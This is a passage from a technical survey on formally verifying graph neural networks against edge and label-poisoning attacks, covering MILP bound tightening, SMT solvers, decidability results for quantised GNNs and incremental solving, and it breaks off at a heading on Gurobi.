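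The new bounds hold only in part of the search tree. Once the solver has deleted the edge from node 1, the sum cannot exceed 6, but with the edge it can reach 9. Imposing "at most 6" everywhere could therefore rule out a real attack. Hojny and colleagues add such constraints as local cuts, which apply to one subproblem and everything below it. Their verifier, SCIP-MPNN, runs on SCIP, an open-source solver for mixed-integer problems. In each subproblem, it recomputes the bounds layer by layer and adds a big-M constraint with the new constants only if the current solution of the relaxation violates it. For example, SCIP adds "at most 6" if the relaxation gives node 0 the value 7, but not if it gives 5, which already satisfies the constraint. The cuts can also fix a ReLU's binary variable once the ReLU's input can no longer change sign. Gurobi does not support local cuts, so the aggressive method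 works only in SCIP.

### Bounds for max and mean

For GNNev, Liu and colleagues derived the corresponding rules for max and mean aggregation. They divide a node's possible neighbours into three groups: fixed neighbours, whose edges the attacker can't change; deletable neighbours; and addable neighbours. Let N be the number of nodes in the three groups and s the budget for changes at this node.

For max aggregation, the upper bound with a budget of at least 1 is the largest upper bound in any group, since the attacker can keep the existing neighbours and add the new one with the highest upper bound. For the lower bound, the attacker deletes the s deletable neighbours with the highest lower bounds, which leaves the highest lower bound among the remaining neighbours. Adding edges can't lower this bound, because an extra neighbour never reduces a maximum.

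The exceptions arise when there are no fixed neighbours and the budget is large enough to delete every deletable one. The attacker can then delete them all, which makes the message 0, or keep only the neighbour with the lowest value. If the budget allows at least one more change, the attacker can also delete them all and add one neighbour with a very low value. GNNev handles each case separately, in time proportional to N log s.

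For mean aggregation, where each change also alters the number of neighbours, GNNev splits the budget into deletions and additions. For any split, the number of neighbours is constant, so the highest mean comes from the highest total. The attacker keeps the deletable neighbours with the highest upper bounds and adds the addable ones with the highest upper bounds. GNNev computes this mean for the possible splits and takes the highest as the upper bound. For the lower bound, it uses the neighbours with the smallest lower bounds and takes the lowest mean.

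There are at most (s + 1)² splits, and trying them all takes time proportional to s² + N log s. Liu and colleagues reduce this to (s + N) log s by using a ternary search to choose the number of additions for each number of deletions. They add neighbours in descending order of their upper bounds. Each new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the new value, so once a value lowers the mean, every later value lowers it too, because it is no larger. The means therefore rise to a peak and then fall, and ties can occur only at the peak. The search compares two positions at each step and discards about a third of the range, so it finds the peak without trying every number of additions.

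Their worked example has one fixed neighbour with the interval [0, 1], two deletable neighbours with [2, 3] and [3, 5], two addable ones with [−3, 4] and [−2, 2], and a budget of 1. For max, the upper bound is 5, which needs no change. For the lower bound, the attacker deletes the neighbour with [3, 5], which leaves lower bounds of 0 and 2, so the maximum is at least 2. For mean, there are three ways to use the budget:

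| Change | Neighbours left | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67 | (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3 |
| One deletion | 2 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 | (1 + 5)/2 = 3 |
| One addition | 4 | (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5 | (1 + 3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25 |

The mean therefore lies in [0.5, 3.25]. The highest mean rises and then falls as neighbours are added. With a budget of 2, adding both new neighbours would lower it from 3.25 to 15/5 = 3.

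For sum aggregation, the rule by Hojny and colleagues starts from 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 and subtracts 3 for the worst change, which gives a lower bound of 2. The upper bound is 1 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 13.

| Aggregation | Plain bounds | Tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | [−5, 15] | [2, 13] |
| Max | [−3, 5] | [2, 5] |
| Mean | [−1.67, 3.33] | [0.5, 3.25] |

Liu and colleagues restate the sum rule in their own notation. Read literally, their version gives a lower bound of 0 instead of 2, because it subtracts the deleted neighbour's upper bound, 5, from a total that included only its lower bound, 3. The bound of 0 is still valid, but looser than necessary.

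The plain bounds for max are also a rather weak baseline. The fixed neighbour is never below 0, so the maximum can't be either, whatever the budget. The simple bound that Lu and colleagues use for max would give 0 here. The budget improves the lower bound by 2 over that, compared with 5 over the plain bound.

### How much slack remains

Liu and colleagues prove that their bounds for max and mean are tight, meaning that some permitted choice of neighbours, with values inside their intervals, reaches each bound exactly. The theorem applies to one entry of one message and doesn't make the bounds tight for the network as a whole.

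The neighbours' intervals may already be too wide, and the neighbours may not be able to reach their extreme values at the same time. Propagation also chooses the worst-case edges separately for each entry of the message, so it may delete an edge when bounding one entry and keep it when bounding another. Multiplying by the weights before aggregating, as Hojny and colleagues do for sum, removes part of this slack. Finally, propagation bounds each node as if the attacker used the budget at that node. With a global budget of one deletion in a directed graph, only one node's first-layer message can change, yet propagation widens the interval of every node with an edge that the attacker could delete.

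Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds of the entries of y_v^(k) in three-layer networks, with one deletion allowed anywhere. The table gives the average gap after each layer for three of their four datasets:

| Dataset and aggregation | Layer 1, tightened | Layer 2, tightened | Layer 3, tightened | Layer 3, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.9 | 104.7 |
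| Cora, max | 0.57 | 5.25 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Cora, mean | 0.42 | 4.17 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Amazon, sum | 46.3 | 392 | 2,009 | 2,678 |
| Amazon, max | 40.7 | 102 | 526 | 611 |
| Amazon, mean | 19.5 | 54.6 | 227 | 467 |
| Yelp, sum | 1.80 | 28.8 | 712 | 7,880 |
| Yelp, max | 0.66 | 5.42 | 111 | 192 |
| Yelp, mean | 0.09 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 34.6 |

Tightening helps in every row, but unevenly. It narrows the final gap by 91% for sum aggregation on Yelp and by only 12% for sum or max on Cora. Even with tightening, the gap grows with depth, increasing about tenfold with each layer on Cora. Sum aggregation has the widest gaps throughout, and Liu and colleagues attribute its slower verification on Amazon and Yelp to these gaps. They timed GNNev with and without incremental solving, but they did not test how much time tightening saves and report only its effect on the gaps.

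### Running times in SCIP and Gurobi

Hojny and colleagues did measure the time, using networks with three GraphSAGE layers and sum aggregation that they trained on ENZYMES and MUTAG. The attacker could both add and delete edges. The global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of a graph's edges, so each graph gave ten instances. The local budget depended on the "local attack strength" s. A node with the highest degree in its graph could gain or lose up to s edges, a node with one edge fewer up to s − 1, and so on down to zero.

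At s = 2, the setting for the main results, the attacker is therefore rather restricted and can change an edge only if both of its endpoints have the highest degree in the graph or one less. Each instance had a two-hour limit on one processor thread, and the counts below exclude instances on which the solvers gave contradictory results.

| Solver and bounds | ENZYMES, average seconds | ENZYMES, solved of 5,915 | MUTAG, average seconds | MUTAG, solved of 1,589 |
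|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, plain | 606 | 5,579 | 680 | 1,575 |
| SCIP, static | 231 | 5,831 | 196 | 1,589 |
| SCIP, aggressive | 246 | 5,817 | 208 | 1,589 |
| Gurobi, plain | 86 | 5,892 | 35 | 1,589 |
| Gurobi, static | 75 | 5,895 | 60 | 1,589 |

Static tightening cut SCIP's average time by more than half on ENZYMES and by more than two thirds on MUTAG, and SCIP solved 266 more instances over the two datasets. A few very slow instances weigh heavily in these averages. The shifted geometric mean, which reduces their influence, fell from 38 to 21 seconds on ENZYMES, a speed-up of 1.8 compared with 2.6 for the average time.

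Static tightening helped more against stronger attackers. On ENZYMES, it raised the number of instances SCIP solved from 4,149 to 4,977 at s = 3, and from 3,003 to 4,012 at s = 4.

The aggressive method improved little on the static one. It was slightly slower overall on both datasets, but faster on the 44 MUTAG instances that turned out to be robust, where the average time fell from 336 to 238 seconds. Hojny and colleagues conclude that it helps on hard robust instances, but the evidence is weak because about half of the time saved came from the three instances with a global budget of 3%. They suggest running both versions in parallel and taking whichever answer comes first.

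### Why tighter bounds can slow the solver

Gurobi was slower on MUTAG with the static bounds than with the plain ones, averaging 60 seconds instead of 35. The shifted geometric mean rose more than fivefold, from 4 to 22 seconds. Hojny and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the high proportion of non-robust instances, about 97%. Tight constants help a solver prove that the margin is positive everywhere, but they don't help when it only needs to find one attack.

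This explains why the tightening doesn't help, but doesn't fully explain why it slows the solver down. The static method changes only the constants and adds no constraints. Presumably the new constants change the solver's search order, and the new order happened to reach attacks later. The slowdown also depended on the attacker. With static tightening, Gurobi's average time on MUTAG fell from 602 to 316 seconds at s = 3 and from 1,113 to 421 seconds at s = 4, although the geometric means still rose.

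The slowdown is easier to see with the aggressive method, since every cut makes the relaxation larger and slower to solve. On Cora, where Hojny and colleagues allowed only deletions and used two-layer networks, SCIP took an average of 0.10 seconds with plain bounds, 0.17 with static bounds and 0.46 with aggressive bounds. All three versions solved every instance, so tighter bounds could hardly reduce the search.

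Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) is the standard way to get narrower bounds than propagation gives. It takes the constraints of the whole model, relaxes the binary variables, and uses a solver to find the smallest and largest possible values of each variable in turn. This captures many of the dependencies that propagation ignores. But solving two linear programs for every neuron can take too long, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that OBBT scales badly to deep and large networks.

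Hojny and colleagues tried OBBT on the 44 robust MUTAG instances, where tight bounds should be most useful. The static intervals were on average 7% wider than the OBBT ones in the first layer, 22% wider in the second and 57% wider in the third. SCIP then solved an instance in an average of 332 seconds with the OBBT bounds and 336 seconds with the static ones, but computing the OBBT bounds had taken 6,045 seconds per instance.

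OBBT does better in ordinary neural networks, at least on some problems. Plate and colleagues applied it to 1,080 small networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers, then used Gurobi to minimise each network's output. OBBT shrank the intervals to 54% of their former width. On problems that Gurobi solved with both the original and the tightened bounds, the time fell to 57% of its former value, but OBBT hardly increased the number of problems solved within the five-minute limit. Minimising an output always requires a proof that no lower value exists, so these problems resemble robust instances more than non-robust ones.

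*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of bounds on a task closer to verification, searching for small changes to images of handwritten digits that would alter a network's answer. The crudest bounds come from a single pass through the network. The other two kinds come from OBBT, one using linear programs and the other keeping the binary variables, which makes the bounds the tightest but takes the most computation. The tightest bounds let Gurobi solve the most problems to a proven optimum within an hour, but the linear-program bounds brought more problems to within 1% of the optimum and did better on a network with two layers of 800 neurons. On shallow networks, the crude bounds did about as well as either. The experiment used only ten images per network, so small differences between the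 methods may be chance.

For ordinary networks, methods such as CROWN, the basis of α,β-CROWN, are much faster than OBBT and give tighter bounds than plain propagation. They bound each layer with linear functions of the previous one. According to Hojny and colleagues, these methods are difficult to transfer to a GNN whose edges can change, because undecided edges make the step from one layer to the next non-linear.

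## SMT solving and properties beyond one prediction

An SMT solver can accept rules such as "if the attacker deletes edge 1, that edge contributes 0" without the big-M constants used in a MILP. It rules out cases using both logic and arithmetic.

### A search driven by conflicts

The solver first replaces every arithmetic condition with a variable that is true or false. The resulting formula, called the Boolean skeleton, describes only how the conditions combine. Here it encodes whether the attacker changes each fragile edge, whether each ReLU is active (its output equals its input) or inactive (its output is 0), and which combinations of changes the budget forbids.

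A SAT solver then searches the skeleton by setting one variable after another. As it does, it passes the arithmetic conditions behind its choices to a second solver, usually a version of the simplex algorithm from linear programming, which tests whether any numbers satisfy them all. This test works on partial assignments, so it can find a contradiction while most edges are still undecided. If no such numbers exist, the arithmetic solver returns a set of choices that can't all hold. The SAT solver then adds a rule, called a conflict clause, that forbids this combination, and undoes enough of its choices to satisfy the rule.

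Take an invented network in which the target has two neighbours with the values 3 and 1. The attacker may delete one of the two edges but not both. The network adds up the contributions z_1 and z_2 and computes y = z_1 + z_2 − 2 and h = ReLU(y), and its margin is h − 0.5. In the original graph y is 2, so the margin is 1.5. An attack needs h ≤ 0.5. The search could run as follows:

1. The solver guesses that edge 2 stays, edge 1 stays and the ReLU is active.
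2. With edge 1 in place, z_1 is 3. Since z_2 is at least 0 whatever happens to edge 2, y is at least 1. The active ReLU makes h equal to y, which contradicts h ≤ 0.5.
3. Edge 2 played no part in the contradiction, so the conflict clause leaves it out: "the attacker deletes edge 1, or the ReLU is inactive".
4. With edge 1 still in place, this clause forces the ReLU to be inactive, which requires y ≤ 0. But y is at least 1, so the solver adds another clause: "the attacker deletes edge 1, or the ReLU is active".
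5. Together the two clauses leave only one option for edge 1. The solver drops all its guesses and fixes edge 1 as deleted.
6. The budget now forces edge 2 to stay. Then y = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, the ReLU is inactive and h is 0. Every constraint holds, so the solver returns "sat" with the deletion of edge 1 as the attack.

The clause in step 3 removes two of the eight combinations of the three Boolean variables, one with edge 2 kept and one with it deleted. If the problem had 30 more fragile edges not involved in the contradiction, the same clause would remove both combinations for all 2^30 settings of those edges. A clause removes this many combinations only if it is short. If the arithmetic solver had also included edge 2 in the conflict, the clause would have removed only one of the eight.

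Suppose instead that the attacker can delete only edge 2. Edge 1 must then stay, which contradicts the conclusion in step 5, so the solver returns "unsat" and the prediction is robust. Both conflict clauses follow from the network and the objective alone, so they would remain valid in a later query with a different budget.

### How this differs from relaxation and cuts

When only edge 2 can be deleted, a MILP solver proves robustness with a single linear program that lets p_2 and the ReLU's binary variable s take fractional values. In this program, y = 2 − p_2 is at least 1, and h is at least y whatever the value of s, so h can't be 0.5 or less. The search above, by contrast, needed one conflict for each state of the ReLU.

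When the attacker can delete either edge, the relaxation is less helpful because it allows half a deletion. With p_1 = ½ and p_2 = 0, both y and h are ½, and the relaxed constraints hold. The solver can branch on p_1 or add a cut, which is a linear inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones don't. The two conflict clauses are inequalities of this kind, p_1 ≥ s and p_1 + s ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2p_1 ≥ 1, or p_1 ≥ ½. Since p_1 must be a whole number, this bound rounds up to the cut p_1 ≥ 1, so p_1 must be 1, as in step 5.

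The two families of solvers also share techniques. SCIP, for example, derives conflict constraints from infeasible subproblems. But the two families tend to suit different problems. In a GNN, a message may add up dozens of contributions, each of which shifts the margin a little. A contradiction then tends to involve many edges and ReLUs, so the conflict clause is long and weak. A relaxation adds up these small effects in one calculation.

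This may partly explain why the leading exact robustness tools for GNNs use mixed-integer solvers or their own search procedures instead of SMT, even though RobLight's paper has "satisfiability testing" in its title. SMT matters more for ordinary neural networks and for GNN questions beyond the robustness of one prediction.

### Reluplex and Marabou

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, far too many for a solver that decides each ReLU in turn. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, puts off these decisions for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, which keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts the values until all linear constraints hold. Reluplex at first lets the input and output of a ReLU take values that don't match. It then repairs the mismatched pairs one by one, by changing either the input or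 the output. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only if the same pair keeps becoming mismatched, so many ReLUs are never split. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Its successor, Marabou (2019), keeps the lazy splitting and adds support for other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum. It also propagates bounds through the whole network and can divide a query into parts that run in parallel.

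Both tools were designed for networks with fixed connections, so they apply most directly to GNNs when the graph's edges stay fixed and only the attributes vary.

### Verifying a job scheduler

Job scheduling on computing clusters is one such application. Cluster software such as Spark represents a job as a graph in which each node is a stage of one or more tasks. An edge from one stage to another means the later stage needs the earlier one's output. Decima, a scheduler from 2019, feeds these graphs to a GNN together with attributes such as the average task duration and the number of tasks remaining. The GNN scores every stage that could run next, and Decima runs the one with the highest score.

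*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents vegas, a verifier that checks properties of job schedulers built on graph neural networks. One such property is strategy-proofness, which means that users can't gain by misrepresenting their jobs. Without it, users would have a reason to manipulate job attributes, and everyone might wait longer. In a query, the attributes vary within linear constraints, and vegas either proves the required behaviour or returns a counterexample.

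The main obstacle is the depth of the scheduler's GNN, which typically has more than 100 layers when written out as an ordinary network. Existing verifiers were designed for fewer than about 20. Bounds that a verifier carries forward through so many layers become very loose, so vegas also works backwards from the assumption that the property fails. In a small example by Wu and colleagues, the forward bounds are too loose to prove that one stage always scores higher than another. vegas then assumes that the other stage scores at least as high and uses linear programs to work out, layer by layer, which values the neurons would have to take. One neuron would have to be −1.5 or lower, but the forward pass had already bounded it between −0.1 and 1. This contradiction proves the property without splitting any activation functions.

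If the backward pass is inconclusive, vegas can repeat both passes with the tighter bounds, then fall back on a complete search. Each backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron, as optimisation-based bound tightening does. Hojny and colleagues found that method far too slow on their GNNs. Wu and colleagues report that the extra computation is usually worthwhile on difficult queries, partly because the programs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel. Unlike those of Hojny and colleagues, their programs also include the assumption that the property fails, which can rule out many more values than the network's constraints alone.

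Many scheduling properties compare one stage with a whole group. To prove that stage 1 scores higher than stages 4, 5 and 6, vegas can often run one check instead of three, because the GNN computes every score by applying the same small network to a stage's final vector. If the vectors of stages 4 and 5 had a single entry each, in the ranges [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], vegas could replace them with one invented stage whose entry lies anywhere in [−2, 3]. If stage 1 outscores the invented stage, it outscores both real ones. If the check fails, the merged range may be too wide, so vegas refines it.

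A user might also submit a job that looks harmless at first but distorts later decisions. To check for this, vegas follows the possible sequences of scheduling decisions for a limited number of steps and checks each step. It reuses the encoding of any part of the GNN that hasn't changed since the previous step.

Wu and colleagues report that vegas was significantly faster and more precise than baselines built on the best existing verifiers. It proved Decima strategy-proof in many cases but not all, and they suggest that the scheduler's training may need adjusting. Each proof is local, since it applies only to the particular set of jobs that the case starts from.

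### Properties that must hold on every graph

Some requirements don't start from a known graph. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give the example of a GNN that detects bots in a social network. Its operator may want a guarantee that the GNN flags every account that sends 100 or more messages a minute, whoever the account's friends are and whatever they do.

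Such a property consists of two sets of linear inequalities, one on a node's attributes and one on the network's output for that node. It is valid if, in every graph, every node whose attributes satisfy the first set has an output that satisfies the second. There is no original graph, budget or limit on the number of nodes, so a counterexample can be a graph of any size.

In a simple example from Sälzer and colleagues, a one-layer network computes ReLU(x/125), where x is the number of messages an account sends per minute. A result of 0.6 or more marks the account as a bot. An account with x = 100 gets 0.8, and a higher x gives a higher result, so the guarantee holds on every graph. With a threshold of 0.9, the guarantee would fail, and they show how their method constructs a counterexample, an account that sends 100 messages a minute and has four friends who each send 250.

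A related paper, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, distinguishes three kinds of question, with a GNN that classifies power plants as an example:

- Sufficiency: does the GNN classify every plant that serves over a thousand users as essential?
- Necessity: does every plant that it classifies as essential have at least three substations?
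- Consistency: can a plant that it classifies as essential be a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 MW?

A solver can answer all three by searching for a graph. For sufficiency and necessity, the graph would be a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. For consistency, the graph is the example the user wants.

These two papers deal with quantised GNNs, which store every value in a fixed and often small number of bits. All networks on real computers are quantised in this broad sense, but many developers also reduce the weights to 8 bits to save memory. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that, on a set of protein interaction graphs, this shrank their models by 74% and in nearly every case changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%.

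### Checking quantised GNNs with ESBMC

Chernobrovkin and colleagues used ESBMC to test how far an existing SMT tool would get with such questions. ESBMC, a model checker, translates code in C or similar languages into an SMT formula and searches for an input that violates a stated condition. The researchers extracted the weights from a GNN trained in the machine learning library PyTorch, then wrote a C program containing the network's computation and the property to be checked. The program fixes only the graph's number of nodes, so ESBMC has to check every graph of that size.

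The GNNs contain batch normalisation, which rescales each value p to γ(p − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β. SMT solvers handle square roots badly, but after training everything except p is constant. The translation to SMT therefore computes a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and c = β − aμ in advance and writes the formula as a·p + c.

Activation functions can't always be simplified like this. ESBMC can handle ReLU, ReLU6, truncated ReLU and Leaky ReLU exactly because they are piecewise linear. It can also handle one smooth function that needs only basic algebra, though more slowly. Chernobrovkin and colleagues excluded Sigmoid, SiLU, Softplus and ELU, which depend on exponentials, and GELU, which needs similar functions. This restriction matters because GELU, SiLU and ELU were among the functions with the best and most stable accuracy in their training experiments.

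They began with a small test network that had three layers and three numbers per node:

| Nodes | Possible graphs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 33.6 million | 10.4 |
| 6 | 68.7 billion | 32.7 |

Chernobrovkin and colleagues call this bad scalability, which seems a little harsh. From five to six nodes, the number of graphs grows by a factor of 2,048 but the time only triples, so the solver does not check most graphs individually.

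The trained network was much harder to verify, even though it had only one layer. Its vectors had to stay very short, at two to five numbers, because each extra entry adds multiplications and loops to the C program. ESBMC needed 17 seconds for graphs with one node and 5,421 seconds, about an hour and a half, for graphs with two. The training graphs had between 40 and 50 nodes. The time presumably goes into arithmetic with trained weights and unknown attributes, where every ReLU adds another case distinction. The edges can hardly be the problem, because two nodes allow only 16 different graphs.

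SMT may still be workable for GNNs despite this result. GNNev can verify neighbourhoods of 200 nodes because the graph is given and only a few edges can change, which makes the problem far easier. The C program is also a very direct translation, without the bound tightening or neighbourhood reduction of the specialised tools. Chernobrovkin and colleagues call it a proof of concept and a baseline, and say that an efficient SMT encoding for GNNs would be a substantial contribution in itself.

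### What an algorithm can decide, and at what cost

A better encoding would help only up to a point, because some questions about all graphs have no general solution. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved this for GNNs that classify whole graphs in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*. The table lists their results and the later ones for quantised networks. All of these results assume sum aggregation.

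| Network | Graphs | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier, real numbers | Any size | Undecidable | Sälzer and Lange |
| Node classifier, real numbers | Limited number of neighbours per node | Decidable | Sälzer and Lange |
| Quantised, no global readout | Any size | PSPACE-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Quantised, no global readout, fixed number of layers | Small limit on neighbours per node | In coNP | Sälzer and colleagues |
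| Quantised, global readout | Any size | coNEXPTIME-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Quantised, global readout | At most N nodes | coNP-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every network and property, however long it runs. Sälzer and Lange prove undecidability using Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle long known to be undecidable. The puzzle has several kinds of tile, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The goal is to find a row of tiles, with repeats allowed, that spells the same text on both halves. For the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, one solution is the row 1, 3, 1, 2, which spells aabbaaabb on both halves.

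A graph can represent such a row, with one chain of nodes for the letters on the top, another for the letters on the bottom, and edges between the chains where a tile begins. A GNN can check whether the row is valid because a few ReLUs can test a condition. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1)) is 0 if x ≤ m and positive otherwise. The GNN runs tests like this at every node and adds up the results, so its output is 0 only if the graph passes all of them. Deciding whether any graph gives the output 0 would therefore solve the puzzle. Since a solution can be arbitrarily long, the argument needs graphs of unlimited size. It therefore doesn't affect robustness near one input, where the set of nodes is fixed, and it doesn't rule out proofs for particular networks.

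Node classifiers are easier to verify because only the target node's K-hop neighbourhood affects its output. The algorithm can unroll this neighbourhood into a tree of depth K without changing that output. If each node has at most d neighbours, there are only finitely many tree shapes. For any one shape, the GNN is an ordinary ReLU network, and methods such as Reluplex can decide whether the property holds. A verifier could in principle check every shape, but this is hardly practical. In a molecule where each atom has up to four neighbours, three layers allow trees with 53 nodes. The result also depends on what the input conditions can express. Sälzer and Lange note that verification becomes impossible again if the conditions can require a node with an edge to every other node, because the GNN can use that node to check the whole graph.

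For quantised networks, Sälzer and colleagues describe a search that builds a counterexample from the target outwards. It guesses the value of each intermediate quantity at the target. Wherever the network adds up the neighbours' values, the search guesses how many neighbours there are and what each contributes, then moves on to those neighbours. It needs to keep only one branch of the tree in memory at a time, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This places the problem in the class PSPACE, although the running time may still grow exponentially. The activation function can be almost any function that a computer can evaluate. The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, even with three-bit numbers.

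Verification is easier if the number of layers is fixed and the limit on neighbours is small. Every invalid property then has a counterexample small enough to check in polynomial time, so the problem is in coNP. These counterexamples can still be large. With 29 neighbours per node, the average in the Amazon graph, a tree for three layers has about 25,000 nodes. Verifying robustness near one input is similarly hard, since finding an attack there is NP-complete.

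With global readout, each layer also adds up the vectors of all nodes in the graph and passes the total to every node. The tree argument fails here because distant nodes also affect the target. Chernobrovkin and colleagues instead group nodes by type, where two nodes have the same type if all their intermediate values agree. With a fixed number of bits there are only finitely many types, so the problem remains decidable even though the graphs can have any size. But the number of types can be exponential, and so can the size of the smallest counterexample. This puts sufficiency and necessity in coNEXPTIME and consistency in NEXPTIME, which is provably larger than NP.

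The proof for the upper limit assumes that sums stop at the largest representable number instead of wrapping round to negative ones. It also assumes that adding k copies of a number gives the same result as multiplying it by k. Some fixed-point formats have that property, but floating-point numbers don't, so the result doesn't directly cover the most common kind of GNN.

If the user sets a maximum number of nodes, the problem becomes coNP-complete even with global readout. The ESBMC experiments, which also fixed the number of nodes, show that a moderate complexity class guarantees little in practice.

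### Exact certificates against poisoned labels

All of these methods take the trained weights as given, so they don't cover poisoning attacks. In one such attack, label flipping, the attacker gives some training nodes the wrong class but leaves the graph and the attributes unchanged. A certificate must then show that no permitted set of flips would change the target's predicted class after retraining. The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the labels and training then determines the weights. A MILP can't directly describe thousands of training steps.

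Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solve this with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is a function that measures how strongly training on one node affects the prediction for another in a very wide network. In the limit of infinite width, training with a suitable loss function gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, that uses this kernel. For two classes with labels y_i = +1 or −1, the score of node t is

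f_t = Σ Q_ti · y_i · α_i, over all labelled nodes i

where Q_ti is the kernel's value for the two nodes, and α_i is a weight between 0 and a constant C. The sign of f_t gives the predicted class. The kernel depends on the graph and the attributes but not on the labels, so every Q_ti stays constant while the attacker flips labels.

Training the support vector machine means finding the best weights α_i. This is a convex problem, so a few conditions describe its solution exactly. For each labelled node i:

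- if α_i = 0, then y_i · f_i ≥ 1
- if 0 < α_i < C, then y_i · f_i = 1
- if α_i = C, then y_i · f_i ≤ 1

These conditions replace the whole training process. Each label becomes a binary variable. The products y_i · α_i and y_i · f_i each multiply a binary variable by a bounded real one, so big-M constraints can encode them just as they encode fragile edges. More binary variables select which of the three conditions applies. The solver then looks for the label flips within the budget that push f_t furthest towards the other class. If no such flips can change the sign of f_t, the prediction is certified.

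The number of binary variables grows with the number of labelled nodes, not the size of the graph, which helps when only a few nodes have labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to several GNN designs and found that robustness levelled off at intermediate budgets on every dataset, where additional flips did little further damage. The certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, but they hold for a real network only to the extent that it is wide enough for the kernel to describe its training well.

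## What a solver can keep from one query to the next

Verifying a network usually takes many queries. To find a node's robustness radius, a verifier tries one budget after another. The strong objective may need a separate query for each rival class, and an evaluation covers hundreds of nodes. These queries share most of their constraints, so a solver that starts each one from scratch repeats much of its work. Incremental solving avoids some of this repetition, but what the solver can safely keep depends on how the constraints have changed.

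### Adding and removing constraints

Suppose a target node has two incoming edges and the query contains three clauses:

- A: the attacker deletes edge 1 or edge 2, since otherwise the class can't change.
- B: edge 1 stays or edge 2 stays, because the budget is 1.
- C: edge 2 stays, because it isn't fragile.

From A and C, the solver learns a fourth clause, D: the attacker deletes edge 1.

If a later query adds the clause "edge 1 stays", D still holds and contradicts it, so the solver returns "unsat" without searching. Adding more constraints cannot make the query satisfiable again. In general, if a new query only adds constraints, every learned clause and every earlier proof of infeasibility stays valid.

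Removing constraints is riskier. Raising the budget to 2 removes B, but D remains valid because the solver derived it from A and C alone. Making edge 2 fragile removes C, and D no longer follows, since the attacker can now delete edge 2 and leave edge 1 in place. If the solver kept D and a later query made edge 1 non-fragile, it would return "unsat" even though the attacker could still delete edge 2, and the verifier could call a vulnerable node robust.

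For solutions, the directions are reversed. An attack remains an attack when constraints disappear, but an added constraint may rule it out.

### Assumptions, push and pop

Much of the technique for reusing work between SAT queries comes from bounded model checking, which looks for errors in a program or circuit within a limited number of steps and then raises the limit. One way to remove clauses safely is to record where each learned clause came from, but according to *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software* (2014), the overhead of this bookkeeping cancels part of the gain. The same paper describes the usual method as solving under assumptions, temporary variable settings that the solver treats as its first decisions.

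In the example, the verifier would introduce a switch variable a and replace C with "edge 2 stays, or a is false". This has the same effect as C while the solver assumes that a is true. The learned clause becomes "the attacker deletes edge 1, or a is false", where the second part shows that the clause depends on C. When edge 2 becomes fragile, the verifier drops the assumption. The solver can then set a to false, which satisfies both clauses, so neither restricts the attacker any longer. As *Tarmo* (2009) points out, the solver never deletes a clause, so everything it has learned stays consistent.

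Without a switch, a failed query can make the solver useless for later ones. The search in *Exact Algorithms for Minimum Dilation Triangulation* (2025) adds a bound permanently and has to build a new solver whenever the bound is unattainable. A switch would avoid this, but the paper does not test one because SAT solving took very little of the running time.

Assumptions also show what a proof depended on. *A Single-Instance Incremental SAT Formulation of Proof- and Counterexample-Based Abstraction* (2010) describes an interface in which a solver that finds no solution returns the subset of assumptions it used. Suppose a GNN verifier enforced the budget only under an assumption. If that assumption were missing from the returned subset, the proof would not have depended on the budget, so the node would be robust at every budget and the verifier could stop.

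A verifier could raise the budget step by step by defining a variable t_k that is true if the attacker changes at least k edges. A query with Δ = 2 would assume that t_3 is false, and the next would assume only that t_4 is false. *Solving the Two-dimensional single stock size Cutting Stock Problem* (2026) uses a similar method to find the smallest number of sheets from which a set of rectangles can be cut. Its formula includes as many sheets as might be needed, and assumptions disable the surplus. Many learned clauses express facts such as "three copies of the widest piece don't fit on one sheet", which hold for any number of sheets. Reusing them made the search faster on instances with high demand. For a GNN, the counterparts are conflicts that follow from the network and the objective alone.

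SMT solvers usually also offer push and pop. "Push" marks a point in the list of constraints, and "pop" removes everything added since the last mark, along with the lemmas that depended on it. A verifier could push "at most one change", solve, pop, and push "at most two changes", while the encoding of the network stays in place. Pop can remove only the most recent batch, whereas assumptions can change in any order. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) used SAT with assumptions because incremental solving was less developed in SMT solvers.

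### What Gurobi keeps

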